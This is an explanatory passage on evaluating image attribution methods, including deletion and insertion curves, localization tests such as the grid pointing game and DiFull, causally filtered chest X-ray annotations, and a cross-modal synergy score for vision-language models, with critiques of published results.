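Grad-CAM has the best insertion area of all 11 methods and the worst deletion area. SmoothGrad has the best infidelity and the worst sensitivity, and the reverse is true of occlusion. Random-direction integrated gradients, which Kowsar and colleagues include as a lower bound, has half the deletion area of Grad-CAM. Its insertion area is the worst, so its low deletion area probably reflects the damage caused by deleting scattered pixels.

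Some of the disagreement comes from the scores. Kowsar and colleagues rescale every map to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it. This discards the signs and sizes that infidelity is meant to test, which may be why infidelity values are so similar across methods. PIC doesn't use annotated regions, so it is closer to a second insertion test than to a test of location. Kowsar and colleagues explain occlusion's sensitivity of exactly 0 by its fixed sliding window, but the same window gives a sensitivity of 0.467 on ViT-Base. Low sensitivity also doesn't show that a map is faithful, since a map that never changed would get a perfect score.

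In the summary by Kowsar and colleagues, SmoothGrad ranks first overall on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on ViT-Base and occlusion on CLIP. The individual scores are more reliable than these average ranks. PIC and AIC have identical values throughout the published ImageNet results, so the averages count one result twice. The average ranks also differ between the main text and the supplement. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Grad-CAM comes first in the main text and guided backpropagation in the supplement. Kowsar and colleagues attribute differences between ViT-Base and CLIP to training because, they say, both use 32-pixel patches. But the ViT-Base checkpoint they list for ImageNet uses 16-pixel patches.

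The methods score nearly the same on PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of bowel tissue. The table gives the insertion area minus the deletion area for ResNet-50. Random rankings should score about 0 on this measure.

| Method | ImageNet | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.481 | 0.025 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.465 | 0.020 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.265 | 0.028 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.241 | −0.029 |
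| Occlusion | 0.175 | 0.045 |
| Random-direction integrated gradients | 0.067 | 0.007 |

Diffuse evidence would have this effect. If the texture that identifies a tissue fills the image, every region is about equally useful and the order hardly matters, as in the toy model with 20 equal elements. But the effect may also arise because the methods are wrong about this network, or because the masked images are too unnatural to give a useful output. The benchmark doesn't include a purely random ranking, which would help distinguish these explanations. It also enlarges small images by interpolation, which makes neighboring pixels nearly identical.

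PIC fails on many of the medical images. On PathMNIST, it is 0.500 for every image with both Grad-CAM and occlusion, so it doesn't vary with their maps. On breast ultrasound images, plain gradients have a deletion area of 0.915 and an insertion area of 0.855. The network evidently stays confident with much of the image missing, so the curves mostly reflect how it responds to the replacement value. Kowsar and colleagues are right to warn against carrying a choice of method over from photographs to medical images, but these scores give little basis for choosing a different one.

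### Tests with a known location

Another approach is to build images in which the location of the evidence is known. The grid pointing game joins photographs of different classes into a grid, for example nine photographs in three rows of three. The evaluator asks for an attribution for one class and computes

localization = positive attribution in that class's cell / positive attribution in the whole grid

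An attribution map spread evenly over this grid scores 1/9. The test assumes that the network finds evidence for a class only in that class's cell. If dog-like features in the photograph of a wolf also raise the network's output for "dog", a faithful attribution for "dog" marks both cells and gets a lower score.

Sukrut Rao, Moritz Böhle and Bernt Schiele addressed this in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) with a setting called DiFull, which processes each cell separately and connects each class's output to only one cell. Any attribution outside that cell is then certainly wrong. However, the separation also rules out redundant or joint evidence across cells. Neither test shows which pixels matter within a cell, so a map that marks only the background beside the dog can get a perfect score.

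Localization tests assume compact evidence because they need a region that contains all the evidence, with none outside it. If two cells show the same class but the reference region includes only one, an attribution that divides the credit equally between them scores 0.5, while one that ignores the cell outside the region scores 1. If a texture fills the image, the correct region is the whole image, and every attribution map scores 1.

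Another problem with medical annotations is that a network may not use the region a doctor marked, as with the lesion masks in Aksoy's study. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning* (2026) therefore keeps only images for which a test shows that the annotated region causally affects the model's answer. This makes the region a better reference for faithfulness, since an attribution that misses it omits evidence the model used.

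However, such a filter tends to leave out distributed evidence. If both lungs show signs of a disease and the annotation covers only one, changing that lung may not alter the answer. If the disease is diffuse, changing one region may lower the output only slightly. The filter also drops images where the model relies on something else, such as a medical device or the wording of the question, even though an attribution could expose a fault there. Images with joint evidence can pass, because changing one necessary part is enough to change the answer. Scores on the remaining images therefore measure how well a method finds compact or indispensable evidence.

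### When image and text carry the same answer

Vision-language models take an image and a text together, so the text can repeat evidence in the image. *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* (Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2026) shows how this affects deletion and insertion when a model can answer with full confidence from either input alone. Removing image patches never lowers the output while the text remains, so even a perfect image attribution gets the worst possible deletion area, 1. Every attribution, even a random one, gets a perfect insertion area, because the text already gives the answer before any patch appears.

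One example pairs the question "Is there a tennis racket?" with an attribution that marks the racket exactly. The deletion curve stays nearly flat. But human annotators drew the box around the racket, so it is plausible but not necessarily faithful. If the model answers from the text alone, the flat curve is correct and the attribution is wrong. Deletion penalizes a faithful attribution here only if the model would also use the image.

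Ky and colleagues propose to score image and text together. Let I be the image and T the text, let Iₖ and Tₖ be their top-ranked shares k, and let ∅ stand for a blurred or blank image or a masked text. Then

synergy in deletion = f(I without Iₖ, T without Tₖ) − f(I without Iₖ, T) − f(I, T without Tₖ) + f(I, T)

synergy in insertion = f(Iₖ, Tₖ) − f(Iₖ, ∅) − f(∅, Tₖ) + f(∅, ∅)

Synergistic faithfulness is the average of the areas under these two curves, and higher is better. As in an interaction index, each formula compares the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects.

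The next table shows the score applied to a model whose evidence is one image patch and one text token among many irrelevant patches and tokens. All values are approximate.

| What the model needs | Image deletion area, evidence ranked first | Synergy, evidence ranked first | Synergy, evidence ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patch and token | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Either one | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Only the token | 1 | 0 | 0 |

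The score works when the model needs both inputs. When either input alone is enough, it scores a perfect attribution −1 and the worst attribution 0, so it penalizes faithfulness in the case that motivated it. When the text alone determines the output, the score can't distinguish the perfect attribution from the worst.

At k = 1, both formulas become f(I, T) − f(I, ∅) − f(∅, T) + f(∅, ∅), which is the same for every attribution. A negative value indicates that the inputs are mainly redundant, so an evaluator could check the sign for each example and report the negative cases separately.

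Ky and colleagues applied the score to eight attribution methods and a random control, using three vision-language models and three question-answering datasets. The adjusted column shows each method's lead over the random control after a statistical model accounts for differences between models, datasets and examples.

| Method | Average score | Adjusted lead over random |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP (relevance propagation) | 0.102 | 0.029 |
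| Rollout (attention combined over layers) | 0.101 | 0.028 |
| Rollout with gradients | 0.099 | 0.026 |
| Input times gradient | 0.090 | 0.017 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.089 | 0.016 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.084 | 0.011 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| TAM | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| Random control | 0.073 | 0 |

Attention-based methods do best, while LLaVA-CAM and TAM, which were designed for vision-language models, barely beat the random control. Ky and colleagues suggest that these two methods mark visually prominent objects instead of the evidence the model combines with the text. The score can't confirm this, because a good image map paired with a poor ranking of the text would also score badly. The random control scores 0.073, more than two-thirds of the best score, so the averages would be hard to interpret without it.

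Evidence that redundancy distorts the results of the older tests is also indirect. Ky and colleagues ranked the methods once by removing and adding image patches and once by removing and adding text tokens. The rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.06 overall, 0.22 on a dataset about whether objects are present, and 0.50 on one designed to require both inputs. Redundancy could cause this disagreement, but a method may also be better at images than at text. With only nine entries to rank, even the correlation of 0.50 is not statistically significant.

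To validate the score, they compared it with an exact interaction index on 200 examples. The rank correlation was 0.92, and the score took 11 seconds per example instead of 281. To make the exact index computable, they merged the top-ranked patches into one unit and the top-ranked tokens into another. Both measures therefore test the same two groups for interaction, so the high correlation shows that the score approximates this index well, but not that a higher score means a more faithful attribution.
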